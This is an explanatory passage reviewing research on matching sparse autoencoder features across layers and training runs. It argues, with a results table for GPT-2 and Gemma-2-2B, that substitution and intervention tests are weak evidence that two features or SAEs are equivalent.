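Cao and colleagues ran substitution tests on SAEs from different layers of the same model. They describe each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by its strength. The distance between two features is the lowest cost of moving one set of contexts onto the other, and each feature takes its nearest counterpart. They then replaced features with their matches, and separately asked a language model whether the descriptions of the two features were similar. These are the results for neighbouring layers:

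| Matching method | GPT-2: judged similar | GPT-2: loss | Gemma-2-2B: judged similar | Gemma-2-2B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts (Cao and colleagues) | 68.2% | 3.775 | 58.6% | 2.74784 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 66.2% | 3.774 | 20.4% | 2.74774 |
| Distance between decoder directions | 55.6% | 3.776 | 17.2% | 2.74781 |
| Estimated effect on the target feature | 8.6% | 3.785 | 27.2% | 2.74804 |

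The loss hardly depends on the quality of the matches. On GPT-2, the worst method had a loss only 0.011 above the best, or about 1% less probability for the correct next token. On Gemma, the method with the lowest loss found similar features in only a fifth of cases. Cao and colleagues take their competitive losses as evidence that the matched features have similar functional roles, but methods with far fewer similar pairs did equally well. The test did detect one clear failure, between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, where the estimated-effect method had a loss of 3.955 and the others had losses close to 3.8.

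Deleting the same features, or replacing them with random ones, would show whether the test fails more often without the matched features. Many features matter so little that almost any substitute would pass. This is especially true of the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues identified, so substitution may be least informative for the features whose matches are in doubt.

Features can also match almost perfectly by direction and still fail as substitutes, because a close decoder match does not guarantee that two features are active on the same inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested two SAEs, one good and one degraded, on a toy model with known features. For each of 22 features that the model represented well, it switched off the matched SAE feature and measured the ratio of the effect on the target to the effect on everything else. The median ratio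 was 169 for the good SAE and zero for the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never became active when the true feature appeared alone, including one whose cosine with the true feature was 0.92. The good SAE had two such failures, both with cosines above 0.9999.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained from different seeds using decoder matching and causal tests, and compares each stability score with that of random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more alike, but agreement in activity and function lagged behind. Decoder matching alone may therefore overstate how interchangeable features from two runs are.

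The result of an intervention can also depend on where one measures it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off single features in TopK SAEs and found that the set of features selected by the SAE at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. A slight change can push one feature below the TopK cut-off and bring in another, so two nearly equivalent substitutes could lead to different lists of active features one layer later.

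Measuring only the model's output avoids this problem but may miss real differences. Li compared two ways of predicting the effect of switching off a feature. The method that better predicted the next SAE's feature strengths was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb form would change. A test of whether two features are equivalent should therefore measure both later feature strengths and the model's output.

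Two whole SAEs can do equally well on intervention tests without containing the same features. Ghosh and colleagues used a test that switches off features linked to one class of text and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored close to those trained on 500 million, although hardly any BatchTopK features had a strict match at 5 million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues gave SAEs random parts that stayed fixed or nearly fixed during training. They randomized the feature directions in one version and the patterns of activity in another. On a causal-editing test, which changes features to alter specific facts in the model's output, these SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Success at changing a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, or that two SAEs have found the same ones.
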